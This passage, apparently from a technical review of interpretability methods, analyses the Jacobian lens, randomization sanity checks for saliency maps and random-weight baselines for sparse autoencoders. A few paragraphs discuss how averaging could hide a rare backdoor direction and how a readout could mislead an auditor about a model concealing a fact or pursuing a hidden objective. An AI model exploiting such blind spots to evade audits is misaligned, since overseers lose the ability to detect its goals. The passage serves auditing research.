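Here a(v) is the average size of the effect on the final layer. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of that effect that remains after averaging over later token positions, and the context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of what remains that also survives averaging over contexts. Both fractions lie between 0 and 1. In the saturated toy case, a is 0.2 and both fractions are 1. In the toy case with opposite signs, a is 1 but ρ_c is 0. A direction's averaged effect would also vanish if the effect alternated in sign from one later token to the next, even if it did so identically in every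 text.

The formula is true by definition, because the denominator of each fraction cancels the factor before it. It therefore shows which directions the average amplifies, but not whether those directions carry the concepts the model is using. It also affects the word lists, because each J-lens vector is a weighted mixture of the directions the average keeps, so no word's vector can point along a direction the average has removed.

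None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along v. Ostrow and colleagues prove that this matters using a model with two directions. The first always has the same effect. The second has an equally large effect, but its sign changes between contexts and from one token to the next. The lens keeps only the first direction, so if the variance along the second is 20 times as large, the lens captures less than 5 percent of the total variance.

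This fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that the lens component usually accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. But it gives an auditor no reason to dismiss the rest, because in this example the direction the lens drops affects the output as strongly as the one it keeps.

### A test with known hidden states

Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on a hidden Markov model, a random process whose state an observer has to infer. Each of three hidden states moved around a ring of possible values, and the tokens only sometimes revealed those values. Small two-layer transformers learned to predict the next token about as well as the best possible calculation.

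This set-up let the researchers vary each factor almost separately. A state that persists longer has a larger total effect. A state that moves quickly around its ring affects successive tokens differently, so its effects partly cancel. To vary context coherence, they added a key that sometimes inverted a state's displayed value, which reversed the meaning of what the model saw.

The lens correctly ranked the states by persistence in every training run, and by speed except at one layer in one run. With the key, the order again matched the theory, but the results were noisier, and several of the lens's directions tracked other things, such as the key itself.

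In theory, a state whose display was inverted half of the time should have averaged to zero, but its context coherence in the trained transformers was much higher. Ostrow and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend to extract information in a form that does not depend on context. If frontier models do this too, complete cancellation may be rarer than the toy arithmetic suggests, which would help auditors. However, results from two-layer networks on an artificial task are only weak evidence about frontier models.

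The theory also suggests a way to recover some of what averaging loses. Ostrow and colleagues multiply each effect by a factor that rotates with the distance between the two tokens before averaging. If the factor alternates between +1 and −1, an effect that alternates in the same way adds up instead of cancelling. In the toy task, these modified lenses picked out the faster states. An auditor could use a family of them to look for information that changes from word to word, such as syntax.

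### The average as a regression

The regression to which Yan and colleagues compare the lens predicts later activations from earlier ones. If h is the activation and y is the average of the final vectors at its own and later positions, the least-squares regression of y on h has the slope matrix

W = Cov(y, h) · Cov(h)⁻¹

Stein's lemma, the statistical theorem behind their comparison, connects this matrix to derivatives. For a single coordinate and a smooth function f, integration by parts gives

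average of f′(h) = −average of f(h) · s(h)

where s(h) is the slope of the logarithm of h's probability density. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², s(h) is −(h − μ)/σ². The right-hand side then becomes Cov(f(h), h)/σ², which is the regression slope. SmoothGrad meets the Gaussian condition automatically, because its user adds the noise. Its scores are exactly the regression slopes of the output on the noisy copies.

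For model activations, the average derivative is not guaranteed to equal the regression slope. For f(h) = h³, both are 3 if h is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. If h instead follows a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance, which produces extreme values more often, the average derivative is still 3 but the regression slope is 6. Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are well known to be heavy-tailed in this way, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the gap and derive a formula for it, but they consider the regression a good approximation in later layers.

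A direct comparison suggests the gap is large in practice. *Sparse Readout Prism* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Jacobian lens and a ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, to English text and applied both to the same activations in Qwen3.5-9B. Their top tokens differed on 92 percent of prompts at the earliest of four layers, and on 49 percent at the last two. The penalty may account for some of the disagreement, but the two maps are not interchangeable.

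The lens may even be useful because of this difference. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, uses the difference to explain why the lens finds intermediate concepts better than the tuned lens does. When a model is processing "basketball", a regression also picks up whatever the later layers usually compute from that concept, while measuring the effect of a very small change mostly leaves those computations out.

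### The position pairs that dominate

The average gives every pair of positions equal weight, but some Jacobians are much larger than others. Yan and colleagues measured the energy of each pair in Qwen3-8B:

E(t, t′) = ‖∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)‖²

Total energy fell from early to late layers. A small share of pairs carried most of it, and this concentration increased in later layers. Some high-energy pairs linked a position to itself or to a near neighbour, which mainly helps to predict the next token. Others involved a few special positions that affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones.

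Yan and colleagues then rebuilt the lens from selected pairs, using 200 texts each time. They counted the layer and position combinations where a known intermediate concept appeared among the top ten words.

| Pairs included in the average | Average number of hits |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Top 20% by energy | 22.1 |
| Top 10% by energy | 22.0 |
| Top 1% by energy | 16.5 |
| Only pairs that link a position to itself | 17.1 |
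| All except those pairs | 15.0 |

Keeping the top 20 percent helped on five of the six sets of tasks and made two-step factual questions slightly worse. The gain is modest, and the count used to measure it does not penalize misleading words. The result is also in some tension with Ayonrinde and Lindsey's finding that some positions contribute mostly noise, since a large gradient can be noise as well as signal. The review's own replication left out the first four tokens of each text because their activations were unusually large.

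*J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, shows how trimming the lens's matrix can produce a false improvement. The full Jacobian lens was worse than the logit lens at recovering the next token at all 11 layers. This is weak evidence against the lens, because it also did badly at this task in Gurnee and colleagues' tests. When the replicators kept only the largest 1 percent of the matrix's entries, the lens beat the logit lens at 7 layers. But its top five tokens were all generic filler such as commas and spaces, and only nine different tokens ranked first across 60 test prompts.

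### The choice of texts and recipe

The number of texts used to build the lens matters surprisingly little. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) reports Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a lens built from ten texts already beats the established alternatives, and that adding more texts brings diminishing gains. The review describes ten texts as almost as good as a thousand, and a single text as "pretty respectable". Even a lens built from one text averages over many contexts, because the text supplies thousands of pairs of positions, but these contexts all come from the same document.

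Including later positions seems to matter more than adding texts. According to the review, versions of the lens that used a single target position only slightly outperformed the logit lens in the quantitative tests. For example, facts that a model retrieves at the name "Michael Jordan" may be useless for predicting the next word but needed several words later.

*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) tested how corpus size affects the J-lens vectors of Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. The broad difference between early and late layers was visible with one text, and the pattern with 100 texts closely resembled the pattern with 1,000. The test compared the overall arrangement of the vectors, so individual word lists could still differ.

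The choice of texts to average over can greatly affect the result. He et al. built Jacobian lenses from 100 English or 100 Chinese texts and applied them to the same activations. On Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses ranked different tokens first on 64 to 100 percent of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses built from separate samples in the same language differed on only 1 to 10 percent. On Qwen3.5-9B, tripling the number of texts left the disagreement between languages about the same, so sampling error is not the main cause.

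Many of these disagreements are translations. On a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, one lens listed "London" and the other listed its Chinese name. He and colleagues broke the scores down into features that related words share. When the English and Chinese lenses ranked different tokens first, the same feature contributed most to both scores 44 percent of the time on Qwen3.5-9B and about 60 percent on Ministral. The other disagreements are harder to dismiss as translations. An English word in the readout is therefore poor evidence that the model is working in English. He and colleagues suggest testing whether readings of evaluation awareness also depend on how often the texts used to fit the lens discuss oversight. An auditor would want to know this before relying on words like "fake" and "simulation".

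Changing the derivative itself has had less consistent effects. In *R-Lens*, Blank and colleagues suspect that errors build up as the gradient passes back through many layers, so they alter the backward pass to get cleaner readouts in early layers. Braun and colleagues, who use J-lens vectors to measure a model's uncertainty, compared the two lenses on Qwen3.5 with the same fitting data. The results were strongly correlated, and R-Lens was no better in early layers. Their test covered only uncertainty, so R-Lens may still help with other concepts.

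### Concepts that averaging can hide

The average can miss a concept that matters only in rare contexts. Suppose a backdoor uses a direction that affects the output in one text out of 10,000. A sample of 1,000 texts has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one such text, and a slope of 2 in that text would add 0.002 to the average. The behaviour may still be visible if it uses a more common concept. The model organism that exploited biases in reward models had a hidden objective, but "reward" is an ordinary word, so the lens could learn its direction from ordinary texts.

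The average is also restricted by text length, because in texts of 128 tokens no effect can travel further than 127 positions. An agent's transcript may run to many thousands of tokens, and a direction that mainly carries information over such distances would contribute little to the average. Concepts that matter mainly when a model uses tools or reads its instructions may also be scarce in text that resembles pretraining data.

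When a concept's effect changes sign between contexts, the average depends on how common each kind of context is. An even split removes the concept from the readout. If the slope is +1 in 95 percent of texts and −1 in 5 percent, the average is 0.9, so the word appears in the list even on prompts where the concept makes the model less likely to say it. The unexpected effect of removing the vector for "France" may be an example. A model concealing a fact might produce the same kind of readout, and an auditor would then see the fact but could easily misjudge what the model was doing with it.

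Researchers who choose a direction in advance can check whether its effects cancel across contexts without extra backward passes. While building the lens, they can record the size of the direction's effect in each context as well as adding the effect to the average. In the toy case with opposite signs, the average effect is 0 but the average size is 1. If the two differed greatly, an auditor would have reason to compute separate Jacobians for different kinds of text before concluding that the direction is unimportant.

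## The randomization test for saliency maps

The second objection to saliency maps, after saturation, is that a map may highlight sensible-looking features whatever the network has learned. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no network and no training data, yet *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) found its output strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Someone who knows that a network answered "bird" and sees the outline of a bird in the map can easily mistake the outline for an explanation of the answer.

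### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo and colleagues test whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned by replacing trained weights with random numbers and computing the map again. In cascading randomization, they start with the last layer and work backward, one layer at a time, until no trained weights remain. They compare the new map with the original at each step. They also randomize single layers while leaving the rest of the network unchanged, to find out which layers a map depends on. Randomization ruins the network's answers, so a map that explained the original answer should change a great deal.

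In another version of the test, the researchers shuffle the training labels and train a new network until it gives the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of the training images. The network can do this only by memorizing, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps for new images match those of a normally trained network, the maps cannot be explaining how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans. An explanation that stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses could not have explained the link between a scan and its correct diagnosis.

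They ran these tests on Inception v3, randomizing it in 17 steps, and on small networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing. They compared maps by the rank correlation between the pixels' scores, computed once with signs and once with absolute values. For photographs, they added the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure based on the directions of edges. All four measures are close to zero when one of the maps is random noise.

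### Which maps changed

Guided Backpropagation changes one rule of ordinary backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation sends a slope back through a ReLU only if the unit was active. Guided Backpropagation also blocks negative slopes. If slopes of 2, −3 and 1 arrive at three active units, ordinary backpropagation passes on all three, while Guided Backpropagation passes on 2, 0 and 1. Its map looks much cleaner, but the values are no longer the slopes of the network's output.

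Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image so that each filter produces a grid of activations. It takes the last such layer, averages the slope of the class score S over each grid, and uses the averages as weights:

w(k) = average over the grid of ∂S/∂A(k)

map = ReLU(w(1)A(1) + w(2)A(2) + …)

where A(k) is the grid from filter k. Because Grad-CAM multiplies slopes by activations inside the network, it is itself an activation-space measure. Its maps are coarse, so some researchers multiply them pixel by pixel with Guided Backpropagation maps. The product is called Guided Grad-CAM.

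| Method | Map after cascading randomization | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes substantially | Pass |
| Guided Backpropagation | Hardly changes while only later layers are random | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Hardly changes while only later layers are random | Fail |
| Gradient times input | Keeps the object's outline, but the signs change | Depends on the measure |
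| Integrated gradients | Keeps the object's outline, but the signs change | Depends on the measure |

Shuffling the labels gave similar results. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten zero.

The common claim that gradients do not depend on the model is therefore too broad, since the unmodified gradient passed the test. The claim probably comes partly from an earlier short paper. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights produce explanations much like those of trained networks. The full study narrowed this finding to particular methods.

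*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* also needed a correction to its result for Guided Backpropagation, which originally showed no change in the maps however much of the network was random. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that a bug in the code had kept these maps identical even when early layers were random. In the code repository for *Sanity Checks*, Adebayo now explains that the method is insensitive to the later layers but not to the whole network, since randomizing the early layers distorts the map. Even then, the map from a fully random network looks a lot like the input image. Insensitivity to the later layers is still a serious failure, because the last layers determine which label the network chooses.

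Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed as high as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are smooth, and smooth maps tend to look more alike than noisy ones.

### Backward rules that lose the later layers

Sixt and colleagues found that many other methods share Guided Backpropagation's failure. These methods replace the gradient with their own relevance score and a rule for passing it backwards. A common rule, which one version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses, divides each unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. For example, inputs that contribute 3, 1 and −2 receive three quarters, one quarter and none of the relevance.

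Repeating this over many layers erases the differences between classes. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit sends two thirds of its relevance to the unit directly below and one third to the other. The explanation for "cat" starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and the one for "dog" starts with all of it on the second.

| Layers passed | Relevance for "cat" | Relevance for "dog" |
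|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 0.00 | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.56, 0.44 | 0.44, 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.52, 0.48 | 0.48, 0.52 |

After a few more layers the two maps are practically the same. The backward pass multiplies matrices with no negative entries, and Sixt and colleagues prove that under mild conditions the product of these matrices converges to a matrix of rank one. A rank-one matrix sends every vector to the same line, so the later layers can affect only the size and sign of the map. Researchers normally rescale maps before looking at them, which removes differences in size.

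The ordinary gradient also multiplies matrices, but their negative entries can keep different signals distinct. For example, if each matrix has rows (2, −1) and (1, 2), two signals that start at right angles stay at right angles through any number of layers. Guided Backpropagation needs a separate explanation because blocking negative slopes makes its backward pass nonlinear. An earlier theoretical analysis, which Sixt and colleagues consider consistent with their results, found that it tends to reconstruct the input image.

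To measure the effect in real networks, they sent two random vectors backwards from a late layer and checked how closely the vectors had aligned by the early layers. They used 200 images and three networks, including the standard image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For most of the altered rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99. The maps these rules produced for the correct label and a random label had a structural similarity (SSIM) very close to 1, compared with 0.4 to 0.8 for methods without this problem.

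DeepLIFT was the only method with altered backpropagation that passed. Its rule lets positive and negative relevance influence each other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too. This is strong evidence that losing negative values causes the failure, at least for the linear rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, also traces failures of the test to altered backpropagation and lists saturation separately. So the fact that the plain gradient passes doesn't show that methods that edit the backward pass, such as R-Lens and GIM for language models, would pass too.

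*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets the maps from altered rules more favorably, as representing the input information that the network used instead of scoring each input. Under this interpretation, the maps could help show what a network responds to in general, but not why it chose one label over another.

### Multiplying by the input

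Gradient times input and integrated gradients use the true gradient, so the convergence argument does not apply to them. Their maps keep the outline of the object because their formulas include the image. Adebayo and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying an image by random numbers instead of a gradient. The structure of the image dominated the result, especially for handwritten digits, where most pixels are zero (black).

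Suppose an image has two black pixels and four bright ones, and each bright pixel has a value of 9. The trained network has slopes of 2, −2, 2 and −2 at the bright pixels, and the random network has slopes of 1, 1, −1 and −1.

| | Scores of the black pixels | Scores of the bright pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0, 0 | 18, −18, 18, −18 |
| Random network | 0, 0 | 9, 9, −9, −9 |

The signed scores have a correlation of 0, but the absolute scores have a correlation of 1. The black pixels produce all of that agreement, since the absolute scores of the bright pixels don't vary within either map.

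Two designers of integrated gradients had offered essentially this defence against the first paper. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) attributed that paper's result for integrated gradients to its choices to ignore the signs of the scores and to count pixels whose score had to be zero. When they corrected both, the scores from a random network and the trained one were uncorrelated. Adebayo and colleagues' later results agree, because the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as they randomized the top layers.

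In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) computed integrated gradients with and without the multiplier to measure its effect. On an Inception network, the maps without the multiplier looked random from the third step of the cascade onwards, and their SSIM with the original was about half that of the maps with it. The rank correlation fell to about zero for both versions, so SSIM and rank correlation would lead to different conclusions about the version with the multiplier.

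It is debatable whether the outline is an error. With a black baseline, a black pixel's score of zero is correct for both networks. But it is a mistake to infer from a visible digit in the map that the network recognised its shape. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) gives the example of an image of a 3. The digit is clearly visible in the gradient-times-input maps for every label, including 5 and 7, and only the colours, which show the signs of the scores, indicate which parts count for or against each label.

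The problem largely disappears for text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues randomized a BERT language model that classifies sentences as positive or negative, and integrated gradients changed with or without the multiplier. They suggest this happens because the method sums the scores over all the coordinates of a word's embedding. Those coordinates have no visual structure to preserve, and positive and negative scores tend to cancel. Attribution patching also sums over coordinates, so it has no direct counterpart to the outline that misleads people in photographs.

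### Cases in which the map should stay similar

The test assumes that the trained and random networks should have different maps. Yona and Greenfeld object that this depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so even a random network that responds to the image could reasonably have a map that highlights the digit. They describe this as confounding, because the task determines both the test images and what the trained network learns, which mixes the effect of the weights with the effect of the images.

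They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to only part of the picture. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to identify the altered digits. In another, they added a rectangle or circle to some of the digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. A third task paired photographs from two groups of categories, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the photograph from the first group.

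Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the randomization test on these tasks. For the image with the espresso and the baboon, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps of a random network and of one not trained on the task covered both. An edge detector would also have marked both. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore overstates the similarity when it calls Guided Backpropagation essentially an edge detector.

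Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and published no similarity scores, but they knew which object each map should highlight, which reduces the usual risk of visual judgement. Their result is also compatible with that of Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld chose the tasks so that training would change the early layers, and Guided Backpropagation does depend on those layers, so it could pass their test and still be unable to explain what the last layers do.

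Another objection is that randomizing the later layers leaves the early ones intact. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) points out that if the early layers do not respond to a patch of smooth water, no later layer can respond to it either, whether trained or random, so a faithful map should give that patch a low score in both cases. Binder, Weber and colleagues kept the layers of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomized the rest, and found that hats, faces and the outline of a fish still stood out while grass and water did not.

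Large activations also tend to stay important when the weights are randomized. Suppose two groups of units of the same size feed a neuron through random weights, and the activations in one group are ten times those in the other. By Binder and colleagues' formula, the chance that the weaker group outweighs a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3 percent.

Skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, as the residual stream does in a transformer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomized one layer near the end of ResNet-34, the network's scores for its 1,000 labels remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should have stayed similar too. This objection is strongest for single layers and the first steps of a cascade, and much weaker once the whole network is random. Researchers still use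 the cascade from the top. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, uses it to check the maps of a new image classifier.

### Noise that passes

If the correct maps differ, failing the test rules out a method. Passing shows only that the map changed, not that the explanation is faithful, since a program that ignored the network and returned new random noise each time would pass with an almost perfect score.

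Binder and colleagues show that this affects the ranking of real methods as well. For two patches A and B, SSIM is

SSIM = (2μ(A)μ(B) + C₁) / (μ(A)² + μ(B)² + C₁) × (2σ(AB) + C₂) / (σ(A)² + σ(B)² + C₂)

where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ(AB) the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ small constants. Independent noise has a covariance of zero, which makes the second factor almost zero.

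Suppose a method always draws the same pattern, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, whatever the network has learned. The SSIM between its maps before and after randomization is 1, so it fails the test. If a second method draws the same pattern but adds fresh noise with a variance of 3 to each map, the covariance is still 1 but each variance is now 4, so SSIM falls to about 2/8 = 0.25. The second method looks far more sensitive to the network, although it has only added noise. Gradients in deep ReLU networks statistically resemble noise, so the plain gradient may owe part of its good score to this effect.

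Binder and colleagues started from a conflict between the randomization test and a blurring test, in which they blurred the 30 regions of an image that a map scored highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on the blurring test, even though they do worse under randomization. Blurring is an imperfect test too, because it creates unusual images, but it measures something about the trained network rather than a random one that nobody would deploy.

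Sixt and colleagues note that most images in standard datasets contain a single object, which hides the fact that a map is nearly the same for every label. This makes the conflict less puzzling, because a map that highlights the object can predict the effect of blurring very well without depending much on the last layers. Such a map would be much less useful for a picture with a cat and a dog, where someone might want to know which parts made the network answer "cat".

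### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, developed two repairs to the test. The first reduces noise by averaging each map over 50 slightly altered copies of the image, much as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the maps. They combined this with randomizing the layers from the first upwards, so that trained early layers cannot preserve the old pattern.

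The gradient-based methods did worse after averaging, while Guided Backpropagation hardly changed, as Binder and colleagues' argument implies. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise that averaging can remove seems to explain only about a tenth of that gap. The rest may come from real differences in how much the methods depend on the weights, or from other faults in the measure.

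The second repair does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates the entropy ξ, which is higher when the scores spread more evenly over the bins. The result is the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

If the entropy rises from 2 to 2.5, the score is 0.25. The reasoning is that a random network's output carries less information, so a faithful map of it should look more disordered. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad on this score, which reverses the original result.

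That reversal is weak evidence in favour of Guided Backpropagation, because entropy does not depend on where the scores are in the map. If randomization moved all the highlighted pixels from one object to another, the map would change completely, but the measure would still give a score of zero. The measure also sometimes ranked a purely random map slightly above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad.

Hedström and colleagues then checked whether each version of the test gave stable results under minor disturbances and different results under severe ones, scoring each from 0 to 1. One of the repaired versions scored higher than the original in all 16 combinations of network, dataset and set of methods, though sometimes by as little as 0.001, and no version scored above 0.74.

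Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to check whether randomization changes a map at all, not to rank the methods that pass. All ten methods that Hedström and colleagues examined, including Guided Backpropagation, meet that standard.

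## Randomization tests for activation-space measures

Gradient times input can show the outline of a bird even for a random network, because it multiplies the gradient by the image. The Jacobian lens has a similar weakness. Each transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream without erasing what is already there, so part of the Jacobian is the same in every model, trained or not.

### The identity inside every Jacobian

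The final residual stream at a position is the activation at layer ℓ plus the outputs of all the later layers. Its slope with respect to that activation is therefore the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged, plus the slopes of those outputs. Effects on later positions contain no identity, because they travel only through attention. Adding up all the effects gives

J(ℓ) = I + L(ℓ)

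where L(ℓ) is the part that depends on the weights of the later layers. The lens averages over later positions instead of adding them up, but for texts of equal length this only divides the matrix by a constant, which changes neither the angles between vectors nor the ranking of words.

The shared identity makes two models' Jacobians look alike even when their learned parts have nothing in common. Take the vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). They share the part (1, 0, 0), and each has an addition of length 1 at right angles both to the shared part and to the other addition. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, is

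1 / (√2 × √2) = 0.5

Without the shared part, the vectors are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the cosine is 0.

If each addition is s times as long as the shared part, the cosine is 1/(1 + s²), which is 0.8 when s is 0.5 and 0.2 when s is 2. A model whose later layers contribute little will therefore look similar to almost any other model of the same width.

### Olmo 3 during training

The clearest measurements come from *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, an undated set of data and notes by one researcher. The Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3 7B as an open model, along with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The researcher chose 32 random directions, multiplied each by the transposed Jacobian of layer 20 at 24 checkpoints, and compared the results. Because the directions were the same each time, any change came from the model or from the texts used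 to fit the lens.

| Comparison | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Random initialization and fully trained model | 0.509 |
| The same two models, after subtracting the original direction from each result | 0.008 |
| Two lenses for one checkpoint, each fitted to a different 25 texts | 0.987 |
| Two checkpoints 1,814 steps apart, after training had converged | 0.9735 |

Multiplying a direction v by the transposed matrix gives v + Lᵀv, so subtracting v leaves only the learned part, Lᵀv. After this subtraction, the similarity to the random model almost disappears, and the trend over training becomes steady. Results from separate samples of 25 texts agree, so sampling noise is very unlikely to explain the difference.

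It's unclear from the notes whether the last two figures include the shared part, but it would make little difference. If the shared and learned parts were equally long and at right angles, a raw cosine of 0.987 would mean the learned parts had a cosine of about 0.974.

The value 0.509 is close to the toy example's 0.5 partly by coincidence. Two learned parts, each about as long as the original direction, would produce it, but so would a random model with almost no learned part and a trained model whose learned part was 1.7 times as long as the original direction.

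High raw similarity also hid a programming error. The researcher at first recorded the activation entering each block of layers instead of the one leaving it, and so computed the Jacobian of the neighbouring layer. The result still had a similarity of 0.96 to a published lens, and the gap looked like ordinary noise. The corrected code reached 0.998, so a similarity of 0.96 can be a sign of a bug in a new implementation.

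These results show that training changes the matrix, but a large change in the matrix does not necessarily change the words an auditor reads. Suppose the identity part gives "red" a score of 6 and "blue" a score of 1. If the trained layers add 1 to "red" and 2 to "blue", the totals are 7 and 3. If random layers add −1 and 1 instead, the totals are 5 and 2. "Red" comes first both times, although the additions are very different.

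### How models arrange their words

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, compared the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words across 23 language models. For each model, they made a table of the cosines between every pair of vectors. They then measured how well these tables agreed between models from different families, on a scale where proportional tables score 1 and unrelated ones score 0 on average. A second version of the measure also accounts for how much real activations vary in each direction.

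They repeated the comparison with the identity in place of the Jacobian and, in ten models, with random layers but the trained unembedding.

| Source of the word vectors, at a late layer | Agreement | Agreement weighted by real activations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained layers | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Identity in place of the Jacobian | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Random layers, trained unembedding | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Shuffling the word labels reduced agreement on the first measure to 0.002. Most of the original 0.78 is available without any trained layers, because the unembedding already places related words near each other and the skip connections carry that arrangement back through random layers. Someone who used only the shuffled baseline would therefore wrongly credit nearly all of the 0.78 to the Jacobian. The trained layers add about 0.2 on the first measure and more than 0.3 on the second. The second is more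 relevant to auditing, because the lens multiplies its matrix by real activations.

Murphy and Brostow also removed the part of each table that the unembedding could predict. What remained still agreed across model families, with agreement of 0.40 in early layers and 0.54 in late layers. The learned part therefore contains structure that different models share, and J-lens vectors are more than a copy of the unembedding.

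Training the layers made no such difference in contrastive encoders, which learn to match pictures with captions using one network for images and another for text. Murphy and Brostow used the trained text network to interpret the image network's Jacobian. The resulting word arrangements agreed across models at 0.40 to 0.77 when the image networks had random weights, and at 0.41 to 0.64 when they were trained, so nearly all the agreement must have come from the text network.

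Self-supervised image models, which learn without labels, did even worse. With a simple classifier added on top, their word neighbourhoods matched those of language models less closely (0.140) than those of randomized copies did (0.174). Ordinary language models differ because their layers and unembedding learn together, but these failures show that a meaningful readout can come almost entirely from the final matrix.

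### Differences in scale

Comparing trained and random Jacobians can also exaggerate the effect of training. Suppose a researcher measures a Jacobian's sparsity by counting its entries above 0.1, and a random layer's Jacobian has the entries 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05. If training only shrank the layer's output to a tenth of its size, the entries would become 0.05, 0.03 and 0.005, and the count would fall from two to zero. The Jacobian would seem sparser, although the layer would still compute the same function on a smaller scale.

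The cosine similarity between J-lens vectors doesn't depend on their overall scale, but stretching the residual stream along one direction could change it, even if the surrounding weights were adjusted so that the model behaved exactly as before. Murphy and Brostow prove that the normalization steps in the language models they studied rule this out and allow only rotations and uniform rescaling, which don't affect cosine similarity. But a rotation does change individual entries, so counting large entries in a residual-stream Jacobian is a poor way to compare models, even those of the same scale.

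For a fair comparison, the random model's weights should be about as large as the trained model's. If they are too small, the Jacobian stays close to the identity, and the Jacobian lens computed from the random model approaches the logit lens, which is already useful in late layers.

### Readable features from random transformers

Sparse autoencoders, which supply the features for latent attribution, can also find interpretable features in models with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its random initialization and with versions whose weights they had redrawn at random to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix.

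To score a latent, a language model writes a description of it from texts that activate it, then uses the description to judge whether highlighted tokens activate it. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for trained and random models overlapped, but in the smallest models, the trained versions scored noticeably better. Scores were close to chance in a control model that gave every occurrence of a token a new random embedding.

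The autoencoders may have described the random models correctly. A random transformer still represents different tokens differently, so a latent that responds only to the word "dog" is readable even though the transformer was never trained. Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each latent. In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while latents in random models mostly responded to one or a few. They also cite work on chess, where autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones, so the readable latents in random models may depend on the statistics of ordinary text.

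*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained language model and randomizes the autoencoder instead, by constraining either its feature directions or their activation patterns to random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features while explaining about 71 percent of the variance.

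A convincing label such as "provocative" is therefore weak evidence that a latent in OpenAI's latent attribution is a unit of the model's own computation. Even successful steering does not show that the autoencoder divided up the activations correctly, because partly random autoencoders do as well at editing as fully trained ones.

### The dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues (2025) ran film reviews through a BERT language model with random weights and found many correlations between its activations and whether a review was positive. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, they argue that interpretability research has a problem similar to one demonstrated in neuroscience in 2009. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs,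 because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

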